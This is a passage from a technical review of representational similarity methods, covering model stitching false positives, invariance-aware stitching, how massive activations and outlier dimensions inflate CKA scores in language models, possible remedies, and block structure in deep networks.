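Under task-loss matching, a transformer layer was most similar to itself in fewer than a quarter of cases. Poor initialisation cannot explain this, because every stitching layer started from the direct-matching solution, which is the identity when a layer is matched with itself. Training then moved the stitching layer away from that solution. These percentages reflect only which layer ranked first, and many stitched models had almost the same accuracy, so tiny differences may have decided the order. Even so, a score that barely distinguishes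 the first block from the last is a poor measure of similarity.

Linear CKA's accuracy fell from 96.11% on ResNets to 34.81% on transformers, which is still about four times the 8.3% expected from guessing. PWCCA scored exactly at chance on both, with one in 8 on ResNets and one in 12 on transformers. Architecture may not be the only cause of linear CKA's drop, because the researchers trained the ResNets on CIFAR-10 and the transformers on a synthetic set of similar images.

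### Activations the receiver never produces

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the hacking hypothesis was right, and tested it with a method for detecting unusual inputs. They built a separate detector for each receiver layer:

- Train a classifier to predict a picture's class from the receiver's own activations at that layer.
- Continue training it so that a quantity called the energy is low for activations from ordinary pictures and high for activations from a large set of unrelated images.
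- Compute the energy of the stitched activations and check whether it separates them from the receiver's own.

The energy is −log Σ exp(z_c), where z_c is the classifier's raw score for class c. It is low when at least one class has a high score. The measure of separation, AUROC, is the probability that a random stitched activation has higher energy than a random genuine one. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two completely.

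With task-loss matching, most values were close to 1, even where the stitched network was almost as accurate as the receiver. The exceptions were early layers matched with themselves or with their counterparts. Some layers matched with themselves ended up with unusual activations even though training had started from the identity. With direct matching, by contrast, activations looked unusual only when accuracy was low.

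This is better evidence for the hacking hypothesis than raw distances, because each detector learned the normal variation at its layer. The researchers also ruled out resizing as the cause. Blocks in a ResNet produce grids of different sizes, so the stitching layer often resizes them, but a version of the network with grids of constant size gave the same result. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, also showed high similarity between distant layers after only five rounds of stitching training.

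### The case for direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, and support this with two tests proposed by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt. Both tests compare a similarity score with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each representation. In the sensitivity test, the researchers remove more and more of a layer's smaller principal components. A good score should change more when the classifier's accuracy falls further. In the specificity test, they compare layers from several copies of a network. A good score should rate two layers as similar if their classifiers are about equally accurate, whichever copy the layers come from.

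The table gives the range of Spearman correlations over six settings, with two architectures and three datasets:

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.72 to 0.86 | about 0 to 0.99 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Direct matching, scored by error of fit | 0.75 to 0.91 | about 0 to 0.98 |

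Direct matching scored by accuracy was the most consistent method. The tests do not include task-loss matching, so they show only that direct matching compares well with the similarity scores. The accuracy-scored version did poorly on the layer identification test, finding the right transformer layer in only 11.85% of cases.

A close fit at the stitching point also does not guarantee a good result later in the network. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined two large vision transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which differ in training data and objective. When they trained the stitching layer to match the receiver's features at the join, only small errors remained there, but the receiver's frozen layers could amplify them, especially after an early join. They addressed this by training the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's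 final features instead.

Mai and colleagues also found that task-loss matching can make compatible models look incompatible. With DINOv2 as the sender and a join after layer 2 of 24, a stitching layer trained on the task loss from a random start reached 25.1% accuracy. Training it first to match the receiver's final features, and then on the task, raised accuracy to 51.7%. Their stitching layer was a small nonlinear network, so these figures may not carry over to affine maps. Even so, they limit Balogh and Jelasity's claim that task-loss matching is still suitable evidence that two representations are not functionally similar.

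### Colour patches, random noise and bird song

High accuracy with unusual activations does not by itself show that the sender and receiver hold different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this by controlling what each network could learn. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In one version, each digit had its own background colour. In other versions, only the digit or only the colour predicted the label.

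The first experiment used a receiver that had learned to classify by digit shape while ignoring colour. When the stitching layers were trained on the version of the data where colour and digit matched, every stitched model was more accurate than the receiver by itself, including the one whose sender had learned to classify by colour alone. However, a sender trained on colour might still pass on some information about shape.

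Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits and gave the sender plain patches of colour. The receiver had been trained only on grey digits. On its own, it classified 99.0% of ordinary digits correctly. The stitched model assigned 100% of the colour patches to the right one of ten outputs, wherever the researchers joined the networks.

The next experiment replaced the sender's activations with 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one vector per class. A stitching layer trained on these artificial activations also achieved full compatibility with a digit classifier.

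They then repeated the exercise with ResNet-50, a larger network, on more realistic tasks. The stitched models' accuracies, for four of the positions where they joined the networks, were as follows:

| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the final layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
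| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes → bird song | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Random noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. "Stylized" is a version of ImageNet in which local texture no longer predicts the class, so a network has to rely on shape. Stitching the texture-based sender into the shape-based receiver worked from the third block onwards, but stitching in the opposite direction never reached the receiver's own accuracy. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the Stylized network's weaker performance.

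The bird-song receiver had learned to identify ten species from spectrograms of their songs. With photographs from ten ImageNet classes as input, the stitched model exceeded the receiver's own accuracy only at the last position. This is a weak example because the receiver contributes only one linear layer at that position, so the stitched model is a linear classifier on the ImageNet network's features. The noise result is much stronger because the stitched model reached 96.6% with 1,000 classes and most of the receiver still in place.

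In another experiment, the researchers stitched a digit classifier to itself but moved every label up by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. At later layers, the stitching layer could learn this too, by mapping each digit's representation to that of a different digit.

These results also weaken the argument that a sender is better than the receiver if it raises the receiver's accuracy, which Bansal and colleagues saw as an advantage of stitching over CKA. On the version where colour and digit match, the shape-based network scored 97.8% alone and 99.9% with the colour-patch network as the sender. With the roles reversed, the colour-patch network went from 68.6% to 98.5%. By that reasoning, each network would be better than the other. Stitching the shape-based network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.6%, so some of the gain clearly came from the stitching layer.

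Untrained senders, the usual control, do not always reveal the problem. An untrained sender gave 100% accuracy on colour patches at every position, because random weights leave colours easy to separate.

### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues attribute their results to clustering. If a sender's activations form one tight group per class, the stitching layer can move each group to a region that the receiver assigns to the required class, regardless of what caused the grouping.

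The geometry is simple for an affine map. Let m₁, …, m_C be the centres of the sender's C clusters, and let t₁, …, t_C be points in the receiver's space that produce the required outputs. If no centre is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), there is always a matrix W and a bias b such that

m_k W + b = t_k for every class k

This takes at least C − 1 coordinates, so ten classes need only nine, and most layers have hundreds. An input at m_k + e, slightly off its centre, maps to t_k + eW. The receiver classifies it correctly as long as eW does not move it out of the region for class k, so the clusters have to be tight relative to the distances between them. The same principle applies in a convolutional network, but the map is more restricted because it must be the same at every grid position.

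Adding more noise around the ten random centres lowered the accuracy of a stitched digit classifier from 99.7% at a noise level of 0.5 to 96.0% at 1.0. The original network scored 98%, so the noise level alone determined whether the "sender" passed or failed.

Direct matching can also fail if the stitching data confound two features. Suppose the sender has the toy layer Y, which encodes only the language of a sentence, and the receiver has the toy layer X and identifies questions by the sign of the second coordinate. If the stitching data contain only English questions and French statements, the map from y to (y, y) gives perfect accuracy. It also reproduces the receiver's own activations, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so direct matching finds the same map with zero error and a detector flags nothing unusual. The mistake appears only on inputs outside these two groups, such as an English statement,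 which the stitched model treats as a question.

### Testing what each model ignores

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) proposes a stricter criterion. If the sender gives two inputs the same representation, the receiver should treat them alike. Ordinary stitching never tests for this because it uses only the inputs in the dataset.

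Their method changes the data used to train the stitching layer:

- For each training picture x, start from random noise x′ and adjust its pixels over 200 steps until the sender's activations for x′ nearly equal those for x.
- Run the intact receiver on x′ and record its response.
- Train the stitching layer so that the stitched model reproduces that response.
- Test the stitched model on ordinary pictures.

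In the toy example, the sender represents English questions and English statements identically. If questions and statements are equally common among the replacement sentences, the receiver's activations average (1, 0) for English and (−1, 0) for French. Direct matching then maps y to (y, 0), and the stitched model can no longer identify questions.

The method needs a target from the receiver. Matching the true labels does not work because the sender's activations and the labels are nearly the same for x′ as for x, so the stitching layer learns what it would have learned from x. The researchers used three targets from the receiver: its activations at the stitching point (direct matching), its output probabilities, and its activations at every stage from the stitching point to the layer before the output.

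They measured success by agreement with the receiver's predictions instead of accuracy. If g and h are the class probabilities from the receiver and the stitched model, the score for one picture is

agreement = g·h / max(g·g, h·h)

It is 1 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 when they put all their weight on different classes.

In the main test, the receiver was an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and one sender had learned from images with a coloured pixel that revealed the class. Ordinary stitching produced high agreement in the deep layers with every target. With direct matching, high agreement appeared latest in vision transformers, only at the last layer. Under the new method, agreement between the receiver and the coloured-pixel sender quickly dropped to chance. It fell less sharply for senders that had learned from the same images as the receiver.

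In a second test, the researchers checked whether the stitching layer would use a clue that neither network had seen in training. They added class-specific pixels to the stitching data, then measured how much agreement fell when they swapped the pixels between classes. Ordinary stitching relied on the pixels with every target. The new method greatly reduced this reliance, often to almost nothing, but some remained in transformers when the target was output probabilities.

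Ordinary stitching had suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (pictures altered slightly to cause errors) were functionally similar to networks without this training. The new method gave lower similarity for these pairs. It gave the highest similarity between two resistant networks, a pattern that ordinary stitching had not shown.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true measure of functional similarity to check theirs against. They rely instead on the scores matching intuition when the networks are known to differ. One sanity check failed in a larger vision transformer, where stitching the model to itself by matching output probabilities did not recover the identity map. No single target was best for every architecture. The synthetic pictures may also be a source of error, since they look nothing like the receiver's training data, and its response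 to them may be a poor guide to how it handles real photographs.

### What may differ for language models

All these false positives come from image classifiers, and the new criterion has not been tested on other models. Stitching may be less likely to succeed this way on next-token prediction, but that is an inference none of these studies tests. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, so an affine map can send at most 769 cluster centres to arbitrary positions, while the model chooses among 50,257 tokens. The loss also depends on the probability given to the correct token at every position, and several continuations are often plausible, so one clean cluster per answer describes the task poorly. However, having many outputs does not by itself prevent false positives, as the result with random noise in the ImageNet classifier shows.

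This problem could affect some of the language-model results in the previous section more than others. Brown and colleagues trained their stitching layers on the next-token loss, so the layers could have learned to produce unusual activations that work. But that would have made the models look more alike, and their main result was a difference. Chen and colleagues used direct matching, and all six of their stitched models predicted text worse than either original. This fits the idea that next-token prediction is demanding, but it doesn't test whether training on the loss would have produced a false match.

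Narrower language tasks recreate the conditions of the image experiments. A multiple-choice test has perhaps four answers and a yes-or-no judgment has two, so a stitching layer trained on the task loss would have to place only a few clusters. Kotama and colleagues avoided this problem by training their adapter without the task loss, and Laubrock avoided it by using no stitching layer.

His stitched versions of Apertus also all predicted the next token well, but they differed widely in how they judged AI texts. Their perplexities were between 6.0 and 6.7, about the uncertainty of a choice among six or seven equally likely tokens.

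Adapting the criterion of Athanasiadis and colleagues to text would require a different way to find inputs that the sender represents identically. Tokens cannot change in small steps as pixels can, so researchers would have to search over whole texts or adjust the embeddings directly.

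## How a few very large activations can determine the score

Like stitching, CKA can make unlike layers look alike. Its score depends mostly on high-variance directions, as its principal-component form shows, and in many language models a few very large activations are enough to create such a direction.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

The large values come in two kinds. An outlier dimension is a column of the activation matrix, or coordinate, whose values are far larger, or vary far more, across many tokens than those of other coordinates. A massive activation is a huge value in a single cell of the matrix, at one coordinate of one token.

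*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) gave an early account of "rogue dimensions" in models such as BERT and GPT-2. These are the few coordinates, often only one to three, that dominate the cosine similarities and Euclidean distances between vectors. RSA starts from such distances, so the same coordinates can dominate its score.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described the second kind. By their loose definition, a massive activation has a magnitude above 100 and is about 1,000 times the median of the layer's output, or more. They found these values in a few fixed coordinates, but the tokens that carry them vary from model to model:

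| Model | Largest magnitude | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | The first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

GPT-2 follows the pattern of LLaMA2-13B. In LLaMA2-7B, the very large activations appear suddenly at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports the same sudden start in several model families, after which the residual connections carry the values to deeper layers. The middle layers of a model therefore share nearly the same very large activations.

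Sun and colleagues also checked whether massive activations occur in outlier dimensions. They used an existing definition of an outlier dimension, which requires magnitudes above 6 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 texts. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such dimensions and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none contained the massive activations.

The size of the largest activations differs greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), a survey of 25 models, found magnitudes of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only about 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, it took very few principal components to account for 95% of the variance. This was not true of Gemma 2, Llama and OLMo 2. However, the survey recorded activations only at the tokens of the words it was studying, so the figure for Llama may be low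 just because its largest activations occur at other tokens, such as a marker that opens every text.

One token can dominate a long text. The two massive activations at the first token of LLaMA2-7B average about 2,557 and −1,507. In a text of 4,096 tokens, that token alone creates a direction with a variance of

(2,557² + 1,507²) / 4,096 ≈ 2,150

If, apart from the massive activations, the model's 4,096 coordinates each have a standard deviation of about 0.5, roughly what Sun and colleagues measured at ordinary positions, their variances add up to only 1,024. CKA also squares the variances, which gives the largest ones even more weight. If two layers share the massive activations, but the rest of each layer's variance is spread evenly over 100 directions that have no counterpart in the other layer, their CKA is still 0.998.

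### From 0 to 0.99999

Suppose one layer encodes only the language of the four toy sentences, as a = (1, 1, −1, −1), and another encodes only the sentence type, as b = (1, −1, 1, −1). The dot product of the two columns is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the layers' linear CKA is 0.

Now add the same coordinate to both layers, with the value 40 for the first input and 0 for the others. Its mean is 10, so centring turns it into m = (30, −10, −10, −10). The products of the columns are:

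- a·a = b·b = 4 and a·b = 0, as before
- a·m = 30 − 10 + 10 + 10 = 40
- b·m = 30 + 10 − 10 + 10 = 40
- m·m = 900 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 1,200

The first layer is now X, with columns a and m, and the second is Y, with columns b and m. The matrices in the CKA formula and the sums of their squared entries are:

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| YᵀX | 0, 40 | 40, 1,200 | 0 + 1,600 + 1,600 + 1,440,000 = 1,443,200 |
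| XᵀX | 4, 40 | 40, 1,200 | 16 + 1,600 + 1,600 + 1,440,000 = 1,443,216 |
| YᵀY | 4, 40 | 40, 1,200 | 1,443,216 |

The numerator of CKA is the first sum, and the denominator is the square root of the second times the square root of the third. Hence

linear CKA = 1,443,200 / 1,443,216 = 0.99999

The difference between language and sentence type now accounts for 16 units out of more than 1.4 million. The added value is 40 times the size of the others, a ratio far below those in the LLaMA models.

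Other scores rise too. RSA with squared distances and Pearson's correlation goes from −0.5 to 0.99999, scaled Procrustes similarity from 0 to 0.999, and CCA from 0 to 0.75.

Debiased CKA is an exception in this example because it stays at −0.5 when the new coordinate is added. The coordinate adds the same amount to every squared distance that involves the first input and nothing to the rest, and the centring in the unbiased estimate removes terms of that form. But the centring no longer removes the whole effect once two inputs share the large value. If every token is a row and the large value occurs at first tokens, a sample of 1,000 texts contains 1,000 rows that share it.

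### Moving a few inputs in one layer

In the example, both layers have the same outlier. An outlier in only one of them has the opposite effect, which Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed. They took a centred layer, made a copy, and moved some of the inputs in the copy by a distance c, all in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the layer and its copy approaches

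ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of the unmoved inputs‖² / (mean of ‖x‖² over all inputs) × √d

where ρ is the share of inputs that did not move. The effective number of dimensions, d, is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the principal components. It equals the width if all directions vary equally, and 1 if a single direction holds all the variance.

The original toy layer X encodes both language and sentence type. If we move its two French sentences far from the English ones, half the inputs stay in place, so the first factor is 1. In X, the English sentences average (1, 0), which has a squared length of 1, and every input has a squared length of 2. With d = 2, the limit is 1 × 1/2 × √2 = 0.71. The score falls from 1 to 0.71 even though the languages are further apart and the sentence types are as easy to separate within each language as before.

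The formula does not include the direction of the move, so a random direction has the same effect. The limit is also the same if the other inputs move instead, because centring removes the difference. If one input out of 10,000 moves, the first factor is about 0.0001. For an input of average length and d = 100, the limit is 0.0001 × 1 × 10 = 0.001.

Davari and colleagues tested how CKA responds when some activations are moved, using an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They took the activations of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output and found a linear classifier that separated the ten classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved one class in a direction that did not cross any of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly dropped to 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both sets with more than 90% accuracy.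 Moving a single image also lowered CKA sharply, but the image had to be moved much farther.

An RBF kernel gave little protection. In a test with two artificial clouds of 10,000 points each, linear CKA fell below 0.2 as one cloud moved away, and so did RBF CKA with σ set to the median distance. RBF CKA was unaffected with σ set to 0.2 times the median, but Davari and colleagues consider that setting much less informative because it captures only very local relationships.

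They also deliberately changed a network's whole similarity heatmap. They continued training the CIFAR-10 classifier to keep its outputs close to the original ones while bringing the CKA values between its layers close to a chosen target.

| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | 85.9% |
| High similarity between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High similarity between all layers | 85.5% |
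| Low similarity between all layers | 85.4% |

They could even make the heatmap resemble a Christmas tree or a sword while keeping accuracy at 85.3% or higher. They also made wider networks produce the heatmap of a narrow network, which changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. For the network whose layers had all become similar, a plot of the last layer showed that training had moved part of one class far away from everything else. The training objective did not specify this change, but their theorem describes changes of this kind.

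The experiment shows that networks with nearly the same accuracy can have very different heatmaps, although networks with equal accuracy can still disagree about individual pictures. It does not show that ordinary training produces such heatmaps, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the problematic changes may not occur in many applications. But language models do produce extreme activation values in ordinary training.

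### Remedies and what they cost

Applying the common remedies to the four-input example shows how differently they work. Without the shared coordinate, CKA was 0 and RSA was −0.5.

| Treatment | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | CKA 0.99999 |
| Drop the first input | CKA 0.25 |
| Remove the shared coordinate | CKA 0 |
| Clip all values at 10 | CKA 0.997 |
| Clip all values at 2 | CKA 0.52 |
| Standardise every coordinate | CKA 0.63 |
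| Rank the distances | RSA 0.73 |
| Compare each input's single nearest neighbour | 0 to 0.5, depending on how ties are broken |

The simplest remedy is to drop the first token, as *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* does for left-to-right models. This keeps every coordinate and removes all the massive activations in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B. In LLaMA2-7B it leaves those at the first full stop or line break, and in Mixtral it leaves many more. It also does nothing about outlier dimensions. A more thorough version drops every token that has a massive activation, as Sun and colleagues define it, in either layer, but in some models this removes much of the punctuation. The remaining 0.25 in the example is due to the tiny sample, because language and sentence type become correlated when the three inputs include one English sentence and one question.

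Removing the coordinates with the highest variance deals with both kinds of large value. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how typing errors, replaced words and shuffled tokens change a language model's activations. Before calculating CKA in GPT-2, they removed the five coordinates with the highest variance on clean text from both the clean and the altered activations. This works well within one model, where each coordinate means the same thing in both matrices. But the number five is arbitrary, and if a layer has only one outlier, the other four removed coordinates may hold useful information.

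Different models need separate lists of coordinates to remove. *LastOPD* (2026), which compares every layer of a student model with every layer of its teacher, removes the 1% of coordinates with the largest average magnitude in each model. In all five models it examined, the largest coordinate had an average magnitude 32 to 83 times that of the median coordinate. A coordinate's average can be high because its values are large on most tokens or because they are extremely large on a few. A single activation of 2,557 in a text of 512 tokens would raise its coordinate's average magnitude by 5, about 25 times the median value in LLaMA2-7B.

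Removing coordinates also means that CKA is no longer invariant to rotation. In a rotated copy of the model, a large value may be spread over thousands of coordinates, so removing five of them changes almost nothing. Removing the largest principal component instead preserves the invariance, but that component may carry real information, as the largest components did in the image classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues studied.

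Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. It keeps all tokens and coordinates, but the result depends heavily on the limit, as the scores of 0.997 and 0.52 show. A limit low enough to keep the outliers from determining the score may also clip ordinary values. Clipping also depends on the choice of coordinates.

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so all coordinates have the same variance. The shared coordinate in the example still makes up half of each layer, so the score stays at 0.63. In a model with thousands of coordinates, one or two shared coordinates would hardly affect the score. However, a coordinate that is almost all noise now counts as much as any other. Standardising also does not correct for duplicated features, another weakness of raw CKA. *Contravariance Theory* proves that two networks can compute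 the same function, and match exactly under a looser standard of alignment, while their raw linear CKA tends to 0.

Ranking the distances limits how much any one distance can contribute, but it keeps their order. In the example, the three distances that involve the first input are the largest in both layers, so RSA with ranks still gives 0.73.

Scores based on nearest neighbours are more robust to a lone massive activation. For each input, the mutual nearest neighbours score finds the k closest inputs in each layer and calculates the fraction of k that the two lists share. It then averages this fraction over all inputs. An input far from all the others drops out of their lists, so it has little effect on the average. When Islam and colleagues repeated the test with two clouds of points, their neighbour-based score settled at a fairly high value as the clouds moved apart, while CKA with the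 usual bandwidth fell.

Outlier dimensions can still inflate a neighbour score. Suppose the shared coordinate in the example is instead (40, 20, −10, −50), so that it is large for every input. It then determines which inputs are closest, so each input has the same nearest neighbour in both layers and the score is 1, even though the layers have nothing else in common.

Neighbour scores also ignore differences that CKA measures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can pass a test based on neighbours because their distances are all in the same order, yet fail one based on CKA because the sizes of those distances differ. A researcher who switches from CKA to neighbours to avoid outliers therefore also changes which kind of similarity is measured. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports CKA, Procrustes and mutual nearest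 neighbours together, so readers can at least see where they disagree.

### Whether the model needs the removed values

Removing a large value from an analysis would be hard to justify if it carried information about the text. To test what massive activations do, Sun and colleagues changed them in a running model at the layer where they first appear. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

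| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero made no difference. The models therefore depend on the massive activations being present, but not on their varying from text to text. Sun and colleagues compare them to bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Tokens with massive activations also attract attention from other tokens. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* describes these activations as implicit parameters because they produce nearly constant vectors that persist across layers.

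Massive activations can be vital to a model and still make a comparison misleading. When every token is a row, they contribute a large difference between the first token and all the others, and this difference is almost the same in every text. Two models that both use their first token this way are alike in that respect, but a score dominated by this similarity gives almost no information about how they represent the content of the texts.

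*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026), a study of steering in six language models, gives evidence about a single large coordinate. The researchers recorded activations for pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained a negation, and averaged the differences in activations into one direction for each of four languages. Adding the direction while a model translated a sentence tended to insert a negation, and subtracting it tended to remove one. To test whether the languages shared a direction, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of directions.

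In each of the three Gemma 3 models, one coordinate was hundreds or thousands of times larger than the median coordinate of these directions. Setting it to zero changed the average similarity between languages considerably:

| Model | Share of the direction's squared length | Cosine with the coordinate | Cosine without it | Average change in steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.2% to 52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 | 0.7 points |
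| Gemma 3 4B | 85.5% to 92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 | 0.4 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.9% to 93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 | 0.5 points |

In the two larger models, the coordinate made the languages look almost identical. In the 1B model, it hid some of their similarity because it was large in some languages and small in others. After the correction, the values were similar across all three models. In the Qwen and Llama models, where no coordinate accounted for more than 3.8% of the squared length, the same correction changed the average cosine by at most 0.002.

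The last column shows the change in steering success, in percentage points, when the researchers removed the coordinate from the direction. The largest change for any combination of languages was 4 points. They conclude that the coordinate has no causal importance for negation.

However, they rescaled the shortened direction to its original length before using it. If the removed coordinate held 85.5% to 92.6% of the squared length, as in the 4B model, this made all the others 2.6 to 3.7 times larger, which could have made up for a small loss from the removal. The experiment does show that the direction works without its largest coordinate. But it tests only negation, so that coordinate may matter for something else. The model itself also kept the coordinate throughout.

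### Scores with and without the large values

Every remedy has drawbacks, so researchers should report the score both with and without the largest values. *LastOPD* does this when comparing student and teacher layers, calculating the whole CKA heatmap twice on the same tokens. Researchers should also report the rule for removing values and the share of each layer's variance that the largest coordinate accounts for. It is best to fix the rule before looking at the scores, because otherwise researchers could choose between removing one coordinate and removing five based on which gives the more attractive result.

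If the two scores agree, the removed values were not responsible for the result. If the score falls sharply without them, as the cosine did in the larger Gemma models, most of the measured similarity came from a few coordinates or tokens, and the lower score better reflects what else the layers share. If the score rises, the large values had lowered the measured similarity. This could explain the very low CKA between the raw activations of the Pythia and RWKV models that Kotama and colleagues joined.

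## Block structure across depth

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) coined the term "block structure" for the large bright square of similar layers that often appears on the diagonal of a single model's heatmap. A few extreme activations can produce this square, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model works in stages.

### Blocks in wide and deep image classifiers

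Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, with up to 164 layers or up to ten times the normal width, and computed linear CKA between all pairs of layers. The small networks showed only the checkered pattern that comes from mixing recording sites. As the networks became deeper or wider, a large block appeared, mostly in the later layers. The block appeared in every training run of a large network, although its size and position varied. Wide networks without residual connections also developed blocks, so residual connections cannot be the only cause.

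Whether blocks appeared depended on a network's size relative to its training data. When the researchers trained the same architectures on fewer images, blocks appeared in narrower and shallower networks that had none with the full training set.

The blocks came from a single direction. In the principal-component form of linear CKA, every term is weighted by the variances of two components. As the first component's share of the variance approaches 1 in both layers, the other terms vanish and

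CKA ≈ (u₁·v₁)²

which is the squared correlation between the two layers' first components. In networks with a block, this component explained most of the variance in the block's layers and stayed nearly the same from one layer to the next. Its share does not have to be close to 1: in the earlier example with 100 directions, a shared direction with about half the variance was enough for a CKA of 0.99.

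When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from every layer and recomputed CKA, the block nearly disappeared. In networks without a block, the first component explained much less of the variance, and removing it changed the heatmap very little.

The layers in a block also contributed little to accuracy. Linear classifiers trained on each layer's activations improved steadily with depth in networks without a block, but hardly improved inside a block. In networks with a block, the researchers could delete parts of the middle stage, leaving the residual connections in place, with little loss of accuracy. Each of these layers still applied a nonlinear transformation to its input, so they were not just copying it. Networks with blocks were not worse overall. Widening a 38-layer network tenfold raised its accuracy from 93.8% to 95.7%.

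In two networks with the same architecture but different random initializations, the layers outside the blocks were fairly similar, while those inside were highly dissimilar. If the block were a stage of processing that every good network needs, one would expect the layers inside it to be similar across networks.

### The images behind the block

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the first component to a small group of images, which they called dominant datapoints. Most test images had small values along the component, but some had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. The same images had the extreme values throughout the block, which explains why its layers shared a first component.

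Dominant images shared simple visual features. For one 164-layer network, they all had blue backgrounds, and for an identical network trained from a different random start, they had white backgrounds. For a network trained on scans of tissue samples, they had clear pink backgrounds.

To confirm that colour was responsible, the researchers filled an image with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. This solid blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the original photograph, while a solid white image had much less effect. The second network showed the reverse.

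Excluding the most dominant 10% of images from the CKA calculation eliminated the block in all three of the 164-layer networks tested. In one of them, excluding 1% was enough. Cosine and RBF kernels responded differently to the dominant images, and the linear kernel gave particularly strong blocks, but removing these images eliminated the blocks under every kernel.

In a 110-layer network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data), the heatmap, including the shape of the block, changed little after epoch 20. The dominant images and the representations inside the block kept changing until much later, so two heatmaps with the same block can come from very different representations.

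Several changes to training weakened or removed the block:

| Change to training | Effect on the block |
|---|---|
| Randomly altering the colours of training images | Reduced |
| Penalising any layer whose first component exceeds 20% of the variance | Eliminated |
| Shake-Shake regularisation, which mixes parallel branches at random | Eliminated at every size tested |
| Starting from a pretrained network | Reduced, but still visible in the largest network |
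| Batches of 16 images instead of 128 | Reduced, but still visible in the largest networks |

The penalty on the first component did not lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. Large networks therefore do not need a block to perform well. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the gain may not come from removing the block, since the penalty could have other effects.

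They studied large networks trained on relatively small datasets, and say that language models need separate study because their training data is much larger and more varied. But tokens with massive activations are a close counterpart in language models to dominant images, and these activations also persist through many layers.

### Why neighbouring transformer layers are similar anyway

A short calculation shows how high CKA can be between neighbouring transformer layers simply because they share most of the residual stream.

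Suppose the stream has k uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. The next layer adds an update with variance ε² to every coordinate, and these updates are uncorrelated with the stream and with one another. Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices before and after the layer, with all sums divided by the number of inputs:

- XᵀX has k ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √k.
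- YᵀX is the same matrix, because the update has no covariance with X. The sum of its squared entries is k.
- YᵀY has 1 + ε² on its diagonal, so its size is (1 + ε²)√k.

Hence

linear CKA = k / (√k × (1 + ε²)√k) = 1 / (1 + ε²)

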